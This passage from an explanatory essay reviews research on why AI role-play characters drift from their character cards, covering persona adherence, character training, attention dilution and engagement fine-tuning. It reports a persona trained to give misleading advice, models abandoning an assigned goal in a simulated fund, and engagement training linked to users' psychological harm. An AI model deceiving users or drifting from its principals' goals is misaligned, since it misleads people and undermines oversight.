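- **Press:** pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- **Oppose:** openly refuse, accuse or challenge someone.
- **Cross:** cross a line through force, threats, theft or deception.

For a decision $d$, let $I_d$ be the set of labels that fit the card, $y_d$ the label of the action taken, and $y_d^0$ the label of the action without the card. To choose $I_d$, the judge reads the card and the situation but doesn't see the action. It picks the label that fits best and, where the card clearly supports it, one neighbouring label. The two main measures are

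$$\text{adherence}=\Pr[y_d\in I_d],\qquad \text{efficacy}=\Pr[y_d\in I_d\ \text{and}\ y_d^0\neq y_d]$$

Adherence is how often the action fits the card. Efficacy is how often the action fits the card and would have had a different label without it. Every decision falls into one of four cells:

| | Action fits the card | Action doesn't fit the card |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label without the card** | The card made no visible difference | The default overrode the card |
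| **Different label without the card** | The card changed the action | Neither the card nor the default explains the action |

Adherence covers the whole left-hand column, and efficacy covers only its lower cell.

In one story, two restorers, Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel, have finished a job in a manor and want to collect their pay and leave. The owner, Lady Isolde Varne, keeps the front door shut and orders her servant to put Caspar in the foyer and Nell in another room. GPT-5.5, playing Caspar, refuses and insists that the two stay together. Caspar's card stresses solidarity with companions in danger, so the judge decided that only "oppose" fitted the card, and it gave the refusal the same label. Without the card, GPT-5.5 had Caspar walk towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". The refusal fits the card and differs from the default, so the decision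 belongs in the lower left cell.

If Caspar had also refused without the card, the decision would move to the upper left cell. If he had walked to the foyer both times, it would be in the upper right. If he had pulled a knife with the card and walked to the foyer without it, it would be in the lower right.

The labels are debatable. Walking where Isolde orders him could count as yielding, though that wouldn't change the cell here. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.51 for the actions taken and 0.43 for the actions without the card). The judge agreed more closely with their majority label (0.71 and 0.66).

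### Cards that models obey but seldom need

| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already fits the card | Card prevails when the default doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% | 60% |

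All six models would score highly on a test that measured only obedience, but about three times in four their default action already fitted the card. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest example. It adhered to its cards about as well as the other models did, yet the card demonstrably changed its action in only 7 per cent of decisions.

Efficacy probably understates the cards' effect. When the researchers remove Caspar's card in round 13, the history still contains twelve rounds of behaviour that the card helped to shape, and a model could infer his loyalty from those. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of actions that the card changed, and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 86 per cent. The five labels also don't record manner, so an icy refusal and a tearful one both count as "oppose", even if the card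 caused the difference.

Other errors could make the efficacy estimate too high. The models' choices were partly random, so two attempts with the same card could also get different labels. The judge's labels may also raise the estimate. On a sample that deliberately included many disagreements between card and default, efficacy was 0.25 by the judge's labels and 0.18 by the human majority's.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the card determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. When the default differed from the card, it was more often too cautious than too forceful. It took a weaker action than the card called for in about one decision in six, and a stronger one in about one in ten. They also found that models softened 20 per cent of the calls to cross a line. The softening looks less distinctive next to the results for the other labels:

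| Card calls for | Share of decisions | Action matches | Action is softer | Action is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

"Cross" is the top of the scale, so every departure from it counts as softening, even if it is a labelling error. The characters departed even more often from "yield", the bottom of the scale, where every departure counts as strengthening. Across all decisions made with the card in place, actions were stronger than specified in the card about 10 per cent of the time and softer about 7 per cent. The decisions therefore show that the model leans towards caution by default and that the card partly corrects this. They are weaker evidence that the model limits how strongly a character will act.

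### Stories that stall

The endings are better evidence of restraint. The human writers resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while 118 ended in a standstill and 102 reached the limit on rounds with the story still moving. The results look slightly better on a questionnaire, where the judge rated the conflict as settled or nearly settled in 44 replays. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later she and the man are engaged. Under all six models, she has neither accepted nor refused when the replay ends.

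Some of this comes from the set-up. The models' instructions permitted caution, waiting and de-escalation, and warned against adding drama for its own sake. Published stories also need an ending, and nobody here was responsible for writing one. But the character cards don't seem to be the cause. When GPT-5.5 replayed all 40 stories without the cards, 27 ended in a standstill, compared with 24 with them, and the central conflicts were further from a resolution.

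The characters still described themselves correctly. The researchers interviewed each character at five points in the replay, and average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and did not typically decline. Isolde's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Claude Sonnet 5, playing her, affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits. Yet when the card called for force, it chose a more cautious option, as did the same model without the card. Across all the characters, the trait score had almost no relation to efficacy.

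A model can also score fairly well in the interview without the cards. GPT-5.5 averaged 79 without them when the judge graded its answers against the cards, because it could infer much of the character from the story. With the cards, it averaged between 91 and 96.

### Why one study found fading and the other didn't

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters fade, but Zhang and colleagues found that they stay. One possible reason for the difference is that ANIMASK leaves some characters out of its decision results. To be included, a character had to score at least 80 for traits and for relationships in four of the five interviews, and show no knowledge of another character's secrets in the first interview. The share of characters that failed ranged from 17 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 34 per cent with Qwen3.7-Plus. Excluding them left 2,824 of the 3,846 decisions, and all the adherence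 and efficacy figures above come from those 2,824.

The exclusion can't explain the steady interview scores, because those averages include the characters that failed. Excluding them also seems to have had little effect on efficacy, which was similar or slightly higher among the excluded characters. Adherence differed most for GPT-5.5, at 0.77 for the excluded characters and 0.86 for the rest.

The tasks explain more, because every event in ANIMASK belongs to the character's own world, which makes it closer to an interview about the character than to a series of requests for recipes. The replays were also much shorter, with a median of 18 rounds. Model calls, including those that ran the world, averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the longest dialogues in the other study reached 60,000 to 110,000. In the interviews by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, fidelity ratings hadn't fallen significantly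 at 18 rounds either.

The position of the card also differed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put it before the whole dialogue, while the ANIMASK prompt puts the full card after the history, so the model reads it shortly before acting. Leins and colleagues found that repeating a description reduces drift, and ANIMASK in effect repeats the card at every step. ANIMASK's six models were also newer, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues had found that larger models stayed in character better, so stronger models may drift less.

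Finally, the measures score different things. In the ANIMASK interviews, a character starts with full marks and loses points for contradicting the card. If Penrice said in the tone of a helpful assistant that he values his marriage and his privacy, he might lose no points, but the same answer would do badly on a 1-to-5 rating of style. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the personality scores of Luz de Araujo and colleagues had begun moving towards the default by the first cut in the dialogues, even in interviews about the character. Nobody has used both sets of measures on the same conversations.

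The two results are compatible if a character's facts and values last longer than its manner, especially in a short story with the character card nearby in the context. They also show that the model's default can gradually replace a character over a long conversation, or influence the character's choices from the beginning without the character fading.

### What this means for romance

These general-purpose models tend towards the assistant's manner or towards restraint, and neither leads to Penrice's declaration of love. The default would probably avoid flirting even without his rule against it. Most of his replies would therefore be in the upper left of the four cells, where the model obeys the card but the card makes no visible difference. If the card lost all its influence, he might start to offer numbered lists, but he would be unlikely to flirt.

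The replays of love stories suggest the same. Twelve of the 20 Chinese scripts were modern urban romances. Relationships in the replayed scripts ended on average 3.3 to 4.2 points cooler than in the originals on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.7 to 1.4 points for the English stories. However, the original scripts tend to end warmly, so a replay can be much cooler without being cold. Zhang and colleagues also don't report results for the romances separately from the other scripts.

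ANIMASK also didn't test whether a model keeps a promise not to flirt. Its scale measures force rather than intimacy, so Penrice's declaration of love would probably count as "press", the same label as asking for directions. The same model also played the other main characters, so there was no affectionate human to encourage romance. *The Assistant Axis* found that emotional conversations move models away from the assistant character, and a friendly newcomer on a stormy night may have that effect. The evidence counts against romance being these models' general default, but it doesn't rule out romance that the user encourages or that further training has made more likely.

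### Training a character into the weights

Since the default comes from training, more training should be able to change it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training* by training three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious assistants. For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease people gently.

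Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. This is the preference tuning described earlier, with $\beta$ at 0.1, except that the preferred reply is always the one in character. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own personality and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these reflections and conversations.

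To test whether the default had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge guessed the choice from the reply. After 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona, which shows that their defaults had become more similar.

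The trained characters were also harder to dislodge. The researchers added instructions such as a request to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. Models that had received their persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. In another test, the conversation already contained a reply from the original, untrained model, and the user then asked for more. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the next reply, and its accuracy is given here as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

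| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This matters for erosion because an out-of-character reply in the history can make another more likely. The second stage of training made the models much better at recovering from such a reply. But the test covers only one lapse and one recovery, and a persona such as "sarcastic" is a way of being an assistant, which is very different from being a married doctor with a village and a past.

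Training also changed the models' style more readily than their behaviour. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The malicious persona was an exception because its constitution called for misleading advice, and the trained models learned to give it. Llama's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 45.9 to 34.1 per cent with that persona. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model is willing to do, at least when the training examples demonstrate the new behaviour.

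Another approach is to train a model to follow whatever card it receives. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had Llama 3.1 8B play patients in therapy, students and partners in casual conversation. A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the character's description, and its verdicts served as the reward for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The researchers compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning and with KTO, which learns from replies marked good or bad. The table shows the share of lines the judge considered consistent.

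| Character | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 62% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Student | 82% | 83% | 59% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 56% | 34% | 90% |

The patient was the hardest role to keep consistent, and only PPO improved it. Models playing a depressed patient tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF contributes to this by making models cheerful. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of RLHF, but they show that difficulty depends on the role. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B were consistent in at least 94 per cent of lines as students and conversation partners, but in only 64 and 46 per cent as patients. A larger model may help little when the character card asks for behaviour far from the model's default.

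The effect of conversation length also depended on the character. Before training, the patient's consistency fell from 74 per cent in 10-line conversations to 57 per cent in 60-line ones. After PPO training, it fell from 95 to 88 per cent. The untrained student's consistency hardly changed with length, and the untrained conversation partner's rose. With only about ten conversations per length, small differences mean little, but this isn't what one would expect if every character lost consistency at the same rate.

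The same judge supplied the rewards and most of the test scores, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge, although a small human evaluation also found an improvement. Consistency can also be the wrong target. One card described Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings. After several questions from the therapist, he admitted that he feared people would see through him. The judge marked the line as inconsistent, though a human writer might call it the best in the scene. The same reward could train a model playing Penrice not to declare his love, but also not to admit that his house has become quiet.

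*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. A small Qwen model generated dialogue from a character summary of about 100 tokens. A slowly updated copy of the model, given a full profile of about 2,000 tokens, calculated its own probability of choosing each word. Training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that it learned to behave as if it had been given the full profile. Because the first model trained on its own dialogues of up to 40 turns, it also learned from conversations that contained its own mistakes.

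Between 10 and 60 turns, the consistency of Xu and colleagues' model fell from 88 to 83 per cent. Consistency fell from 86 to 74 per cent in a model trained with a version of the reinforcement learning used by Abdulhai and colleagues, and from 82 to 60 per cent in one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also divided each model's performance with the brief summary by its performance with the full profile. The ratio was 0.86 for their method, 0.78 for reinforcement learning and 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning. Their model depended less on the full profile, though the profile still helped. A high ratio isn't enough by itself, since a model that ignored both descriptions would score 1.

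These studies show that training can change a model's default behavior or make it follow its character card for longer. They don't show whether a trained character would still avoid decisive action in a story like those in ANIMASK. Zhang and colleagues leave that question open because researchers can't delete a character from a model's weights as they can delete a card. Researchers could still compare the model before and after training. None of the three training studies tested a rule like Penrice's.

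## Dilution of the instruction by a long conversation

Training can build a character into a model's weights, but most characters exist only as a card at the top of the context. Dr Penrice's card might be 500 tokens long, and by the night of the storm the conversation after it could be a hundred times longer. According to the dilution explanation, the card loses influence as the text after it grows, even though the whole card is still in the context.

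### How a model divides its attention

A language model writes one token at a time. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model has many attention heads, arranged in layers. Each head scores every token in the context for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, its weight is

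$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. If a head scored all tokens equally, a card of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more would receive $P/(P+t)$ of the weight. The table shows this share for a 500-token card, along with the share from a head that gives each card token ten times the weight of any other token.

| Tokens after the card | Card's share, equal weights | Card's share, tenfold weight |
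|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 33% |
| 49,500 | 1% | 9% |

The line "never flirts with the user" is about six tokens long. If every token received equal attention weight, the line's share after 49,500 tokens would be about 0.01 per cent.

Trained models don't weight tokens equally, because they learn to give high scores to tokens that help with prediction. To keep a 20 per cent share after 49,500 tokens, each card token would need about 25 times the weight of an ordinary one. Weight grows exponentially with score, so a score about 3.2 higher is enough. Training could therefore offset the dilution, at least over the length of an ordinary conversation.

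A large share of attention can also go to a token with no useful content, which researchers call an attention sink. Qiu and colleagues, cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found that 46.7 per cent of a 15-billion-parameter model's attention went to the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they keep a model from blending together too much information from different tokens. The amount of attention a stretch of text receives is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the reply.

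### Attention that falls between turns

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed that falling attention causes drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as to always reply in French or with joy, and let the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. The 100 system prompts included characters, answer formats and facts to remember. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the last message it had received with a preset question, and a short program scored the answer.

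In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B, the model followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on, and gradually began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen. It could only have picked up that behaviour from the other copy's messages, and the fading of its own prompt doesn't explain why it did.

Li and colleagues then measured how much attention the smaller Llama 2 7B gave the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If the model had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have fallen smoothly with every token, no matter who wrote it. They suggest that the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in the model's internal space, while the user's text introduces new directions. They proved a version of this for a simplified model. If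 it holds for real models, the newcomer's messages dilute Penrice's card more than Penrice's own replies do.

The researchers wrote that the data show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. Even the evidence for co-occurrence is weak, because the published attention curves come from a single head in a model one-tenth the size of the one whose drift they measured.

Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share of attention $\pi$ at every head:

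$$\pi'=\pi^{k},\qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

Split-softmax raises the system prompt's share of attention to the power $k$, which reduces the weights of all other tokens. With $k=0.5$, a share of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent, and 20 per cent becomes 45. The model followed its prompt better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. At the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt early in the conversation, but worse later.

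They also tried classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. This worked very well in the first round and much less well later. Fading of the prompt's influence would explain the decline, since there would be less difference to exaggerate. The success of split-softmax is weaker evidence of fading, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whether or not attention to it had fallen.

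### What remains of a prompt inside the model

A more direct test is to change the prompt and see how long the change affects the model's hidden states, which are its activations at each token. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put two different prompts before the same text and compared the hidden states. Any difference had to come from the prompts, since the text was identical. The title refers to the theorem that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

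The prompts were about 30 tokens long, and the text after them came from Wikipedia. Some pairs differed by one word, while others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. The difference between hidden states shrank roughly as a power of the distance $t$ from the prompt:

$$\|h_{x'}(t)-h_{x}(t)\|\;\propto\;t^{-\alpha}$$

In the deeper layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, a hundredfold increase in distance makes the difference about 16 times smaller, since $100^{0.6}\approx16$. Each doubling of the distance removes about a third of what is left, so the difference shrinks by the same proportion between tokens 100 and 200 as between tokens 25,000 and 50,000. If a character card fades in this way, most of the fading happens early.

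Bigger differences between prompts left bigger traces, but the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as a one-word change.

A prompt can affect a later token directly, when the model attends to the prompt, or indirectly, through intermediate tokens whose hidden states already carry traces of it. Xiang calls the indirect path relay. In untrained networks, relay preserved a long tail of influence, and $\alpha$ in most layers was only about 0.2 to 0.5. Training weakened relay early on, before attention sinks appeared, so the prompt's influence faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones.

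The theorem itself gives an upper limit on the difference. For a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens,

$$\|h_{x'}(t)-h_{x}(t)\|\le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model. The $P/t$ part comes from dilution and the logarithms come from relay. In the long run the difference must vanish, but the limit says nothing useful until $t$ is much larger than $P\,e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In three early layers of one small trained model, $\Delta$ was typically 17 or 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. For a 30-token prompt, the limit would start to matter only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore measurements, and the theorem doesn't predict them.

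To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with distance, enough to cancel the dilution that equal weights would produce. In the last layer measured, $\alpha$ fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered $\alpha$ only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution contributes to the fading, although the boost also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 16 per cent.

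When the system prompt told a small Qwen chat model to answer only in French, a half-strength boost raised the share of long outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. For a model three times as large, the share rose from 84 to at least 94 per cent. The share of eight-turn conversations that stayed in French throughout rose from 78 to 84 and 91 per cent with weaker boosts, but this could be chance, because there were only 32 conversations per setting.

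A constant boost of the same average strength worked about as well as one that grew with distance. So extra attention to an instruction helps, but these results don't show that the instruction had failed because attention to it had fallen. The boost also made the larger model discuss the instruction more often, so a model playing Penrice might keep telling the newcomer that he never flirts. The share of long outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent.

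These results may not apply to Penrice, for two main reasons. First, the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the models in the fading measurements had no chat training. Second, the experimenter fixed the text after the prompt, and nothing in an encyclopedia article would direct a model's attention back to an instruction. A question such as "Will you stay for dinner?" might raise the attention score of the rule about flirting just when the rule applies. A small difference in hidden states can also change a reply. Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually restate the rule they had just broken, so the information was still available to them.

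### A fading instruction or a competing one

A long conversation does more than put distance between the card and the next reply. It also contains dozens of examples of how the character talks, and language models are good at continuing a pattern. Penrice may break his rule because its influence has faded, or because his recent replies set a stronger example. The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the history:

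| Change | If the card is fading | If the history is competing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the dialogue with meaningless text of equal length | Drift remains | Drift mostly disappears |
| Add lapses without adding length | No change | Drift increases |
| Repeat the card just before the next reply | Full recovery | Partial recovery |

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of a long task and meaningless text on models managing a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set the goal of cutting emissions but told the model to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most models were at returning to the emissions goal. When the researchers replaced that phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case and grew only slightly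 with length.

Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies and actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

The result counts against distance alone as the cause, but a weaker form of dilution remains possible. A trained model can learn to ignore a token repeated thousands of times, but real dialogue contains text worth attending to. Xiang found that the prompt faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained models when the later text consisted of sentences in random order. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that coherent text draws more attention away from the prompt. If so, the prompt fades partly because later text competes with it for attention.

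*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test how earlier lapses in the context affect a model. Most of the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over a run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

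In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The old instruction was no longer in the context, so for these two models, just 15 steps of their own earlier actions were enough to outweigh the new instruction.

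Other studies find that models copy their own earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models attended strongly to their earlier replies when writing new ones and imitated them as if they were worked examples. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their previous answer about equally closely whether the conversation before it was of high or low quality. Most failures in long conversations started with an earlier response.

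Imitation can also preserve a character. When Xiang let models write freely after different prompts, the prompt's wording and genre soon could no longer be detected in the text, but the text usually stayed in the prompt's language. A model that begins in French keeps reading French, which makes it more likely to continue in French. Twenty curt replies from Penrice would similarly help keep him curt, as his card specifies, even if the card's own influence had faded.

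Imitating earlier replies helps a model follow a requirement more than it helps it follow a ban. If the character card says that Penrice always mentions the weather, every reply that obeys gives the model an example to copy. If the card says that Penrice never flirts, a reply that obeys shows no sign of the rule, but a reply that breaks it gives the model an example of flirting. This may be why Gamage found that some models increasingly broke bans while they kept following instructions to include something. Fading alone should weaken both kinds of instruction.

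### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, separated the effects of length and content in much longer conversations. They collected 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI coding tools, the longest with over 2,000 user messages. They paused a session at various points and asked a model questions such as "What is your favourite programming language?", each in a separate copy of the conversation. For comparison, the same model answered after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

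After filler, a model typically answered that it had no preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python and explain why. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 2.23 to 1.40, while Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. On simple factual questions, scores were almost the same after the session as after filler.

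Both versions were equally long, so length alone can't explain the gap. Real sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect, as did the original session in shuffled order, so the cause seems to be something common to real working conversations. The drift had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and declined slightly after that. If the card had been slowly losing influence, the drift would have increased.

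When a session fills the context window, coding tools often compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. If accumulated text caused the drift, compaction should reduce it, but the average change across 169 compactions was only 0.03 points. This test is limited because most measurements already used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, though tests with the full text gave similar results.

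In a test on Claude Sonnet 5, a short anchoring prompt reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a brief answer. The average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 and stayed close to that level about 100 messages later. But the anchoring prompt nearly gave away the answers to questions about preferences, and similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, also raised the score to about 2, so part of the benefit came from any fresh, orderly exchange. In four Claude models, the anchoring prompt worked slightly better than a similar reminder in the system prompt, which fits the idea that nearby text has more influence.

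These models had no character card and drifted from the manner they had learned in training. The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of 0.17 points according to the main judge, but five judges disagreed on whether the average gap was positive. They agreed more on which models drifted more. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. Such large differences suggest that long conversations do not all dilute instructions in the same way.

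### Reminders as a remedy and a test

If a character card loses influence only because it is far back in the conversation, repeating it just before a reply should restore the character. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations with their simulated pupils and compared three kinds of reminder. One repeated the whole character description. Another was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona. For the third, a separate model compared the pupil's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short instruction about what to correct. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

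| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average score at the end, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Whole description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | 87% | 18.9 |

All groups began at about 26 or 27. The first two kinds of reminder came either on a fixed schedule or only when the software detected drift, and the timing made no consistent difference. This may be partly because a system that waits for drift always reacts late. Waiting also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because the software detected drift so often that it sent at least as many as the fixed schedule did.

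With the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points between measurements when there was no reminder and rose by 0.8 points on average when the model received the whole description. This is some support for fading, but the reminders stopped the decline only temporarily. At the last measurement, the pupils scored only half of what they had at the start, even though the model had reread the whole description just two replies earlier.

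Each score covered two of the pupil's replies, but the model saw the reminder for only one of them, so a full recovery in that reply would look smaller in the score. The subject of the conversation may also matter, because a pupil who has already described forgetting his homework has less reason to mention it again, even if the card's influence has not weakened.

The behaviour-specific instruction was two to four sentences long, yet it worked much better than the full description. Fading doesn't predict this, since the full description restores the whole card. Competition might, because a specific correction identifies the recent habit the model should break. But the instruction also had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote it could see the pupil's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. For Penrice, the equivalent would be "You have grown too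 tender in the last few replies; be brief and change the subject", but someone would have to notice the tenderness before writing it.

### What replaces the constraint

Dilution can explain why a card loses its hold, but a separate explanation has to account for what the model does instead. The idea behind classifier-free guidance makes this precise. Let $o_0$ be the odds that Penrice flirts in his next reply if the card is missing but the rest of the conversation is there, and $o_1$ the odds when the card has its full effect. If a share $w$ of that effect remains, a simple model of fading is

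$$\log o = \log o_0 + w\,(\log o_1-\log o_0)$$

In the earlier invented example, the card reduced flirting from 30 to 5 per cent of replies, dividing its odds by about eight. The table applies the same factor to three situations.

| Flirting without the card | Card at full strength | Card at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5% | 13% |
| 96% | 75% | 89% |

As the card's influence fades, flirting rises towards the rate in the left-hand column but can't go above it. If the model would hardly ever flirt without the card, fading alone won't make Penrice flirt often, however long the conversation gets. If he declares his love, something else must already have made romance likely, such as the candlelit scene, his own earlier lapses or the model's training.

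Researchers could measure this by stopping the conversation at the fortieth reply, deleting the card and generating the reply many times, much as ANIMASK did for choices in its stories. If Penrice flirts much more often without the card, the card is still working, and the pressure towards romance comes from elsewhere. Repeating the test at the fifth and twentieth replies would show whether the card's effect had shrunk. Swapping his tender replies for reserved ones of equal length, as in the proposed test for an attractor, would then show whether the card's effect fades as the conversation gets longer or whether the tender replies outweigh it.

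## Training for engagement

As the card's influence fades, Penrice can only revert to what the model would do without it, so something else must explain a declaration of love. One candidate is engagement-oriented fine-tuning, because affection could plausibly keep users coming back. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, their conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. This is a correlation in a small and unusual group, and someone in love with a chatbot will probably keep writing whatever it replies. But a program that learns to predict which replies keep people talking could pick up the same correlation.

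### From a reaction to a reward

Software first logs what the user did after each reply, such as writing again, leaving, pressing thumbs-up or asking for another version. Developers then train a model to predict that behaviour. If $s$ is 1 when the user reacted and 0 otherwise, and $u(x,y)$ is the predicted probability of a reaction to reply $y$ in conversation $x$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[s\log u(x,y)+(1-s)\log(1-u(x,y))\big]$$

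Developers then use the prediction to score new replies. They need a predictor because training has to compare replies that no user has seen or reacted to.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-$N$ selection. The model writes $N$ replies and the software sends the one with the highest score, so the model doesn't change. If a certain kind of reply has probability $q$ and always scores highest, selection sends it with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. If Penrice's model flirts in 5 per cent of its drafts, it will flirt in at most 19 per cent of the replies sent under best-of-4 and at most 56 per cent under best-of-16.

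Developers can also change the model, by fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring replies or by reinforcement learning. This training has no such limit, because a large enough reward can make a rare reply the usual one.

An early experiment showed that a model can draw warmer reactions without having better conversations. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), people chatted with more than 40 small dialogue models and could vote on replies. They seldom voted, so the researchers looked for signs of approval in what people wrote, such as laughter and positive sentiment. Conversation length wasn't a useful sign, because it was no greater for replies that people had voted up. Models trained on a combination of the useful signs drew warmer reactions than the original model, but people rated their conversations lower overall, partly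 because the models repeated themselves.

### Chai Research and the users who came back

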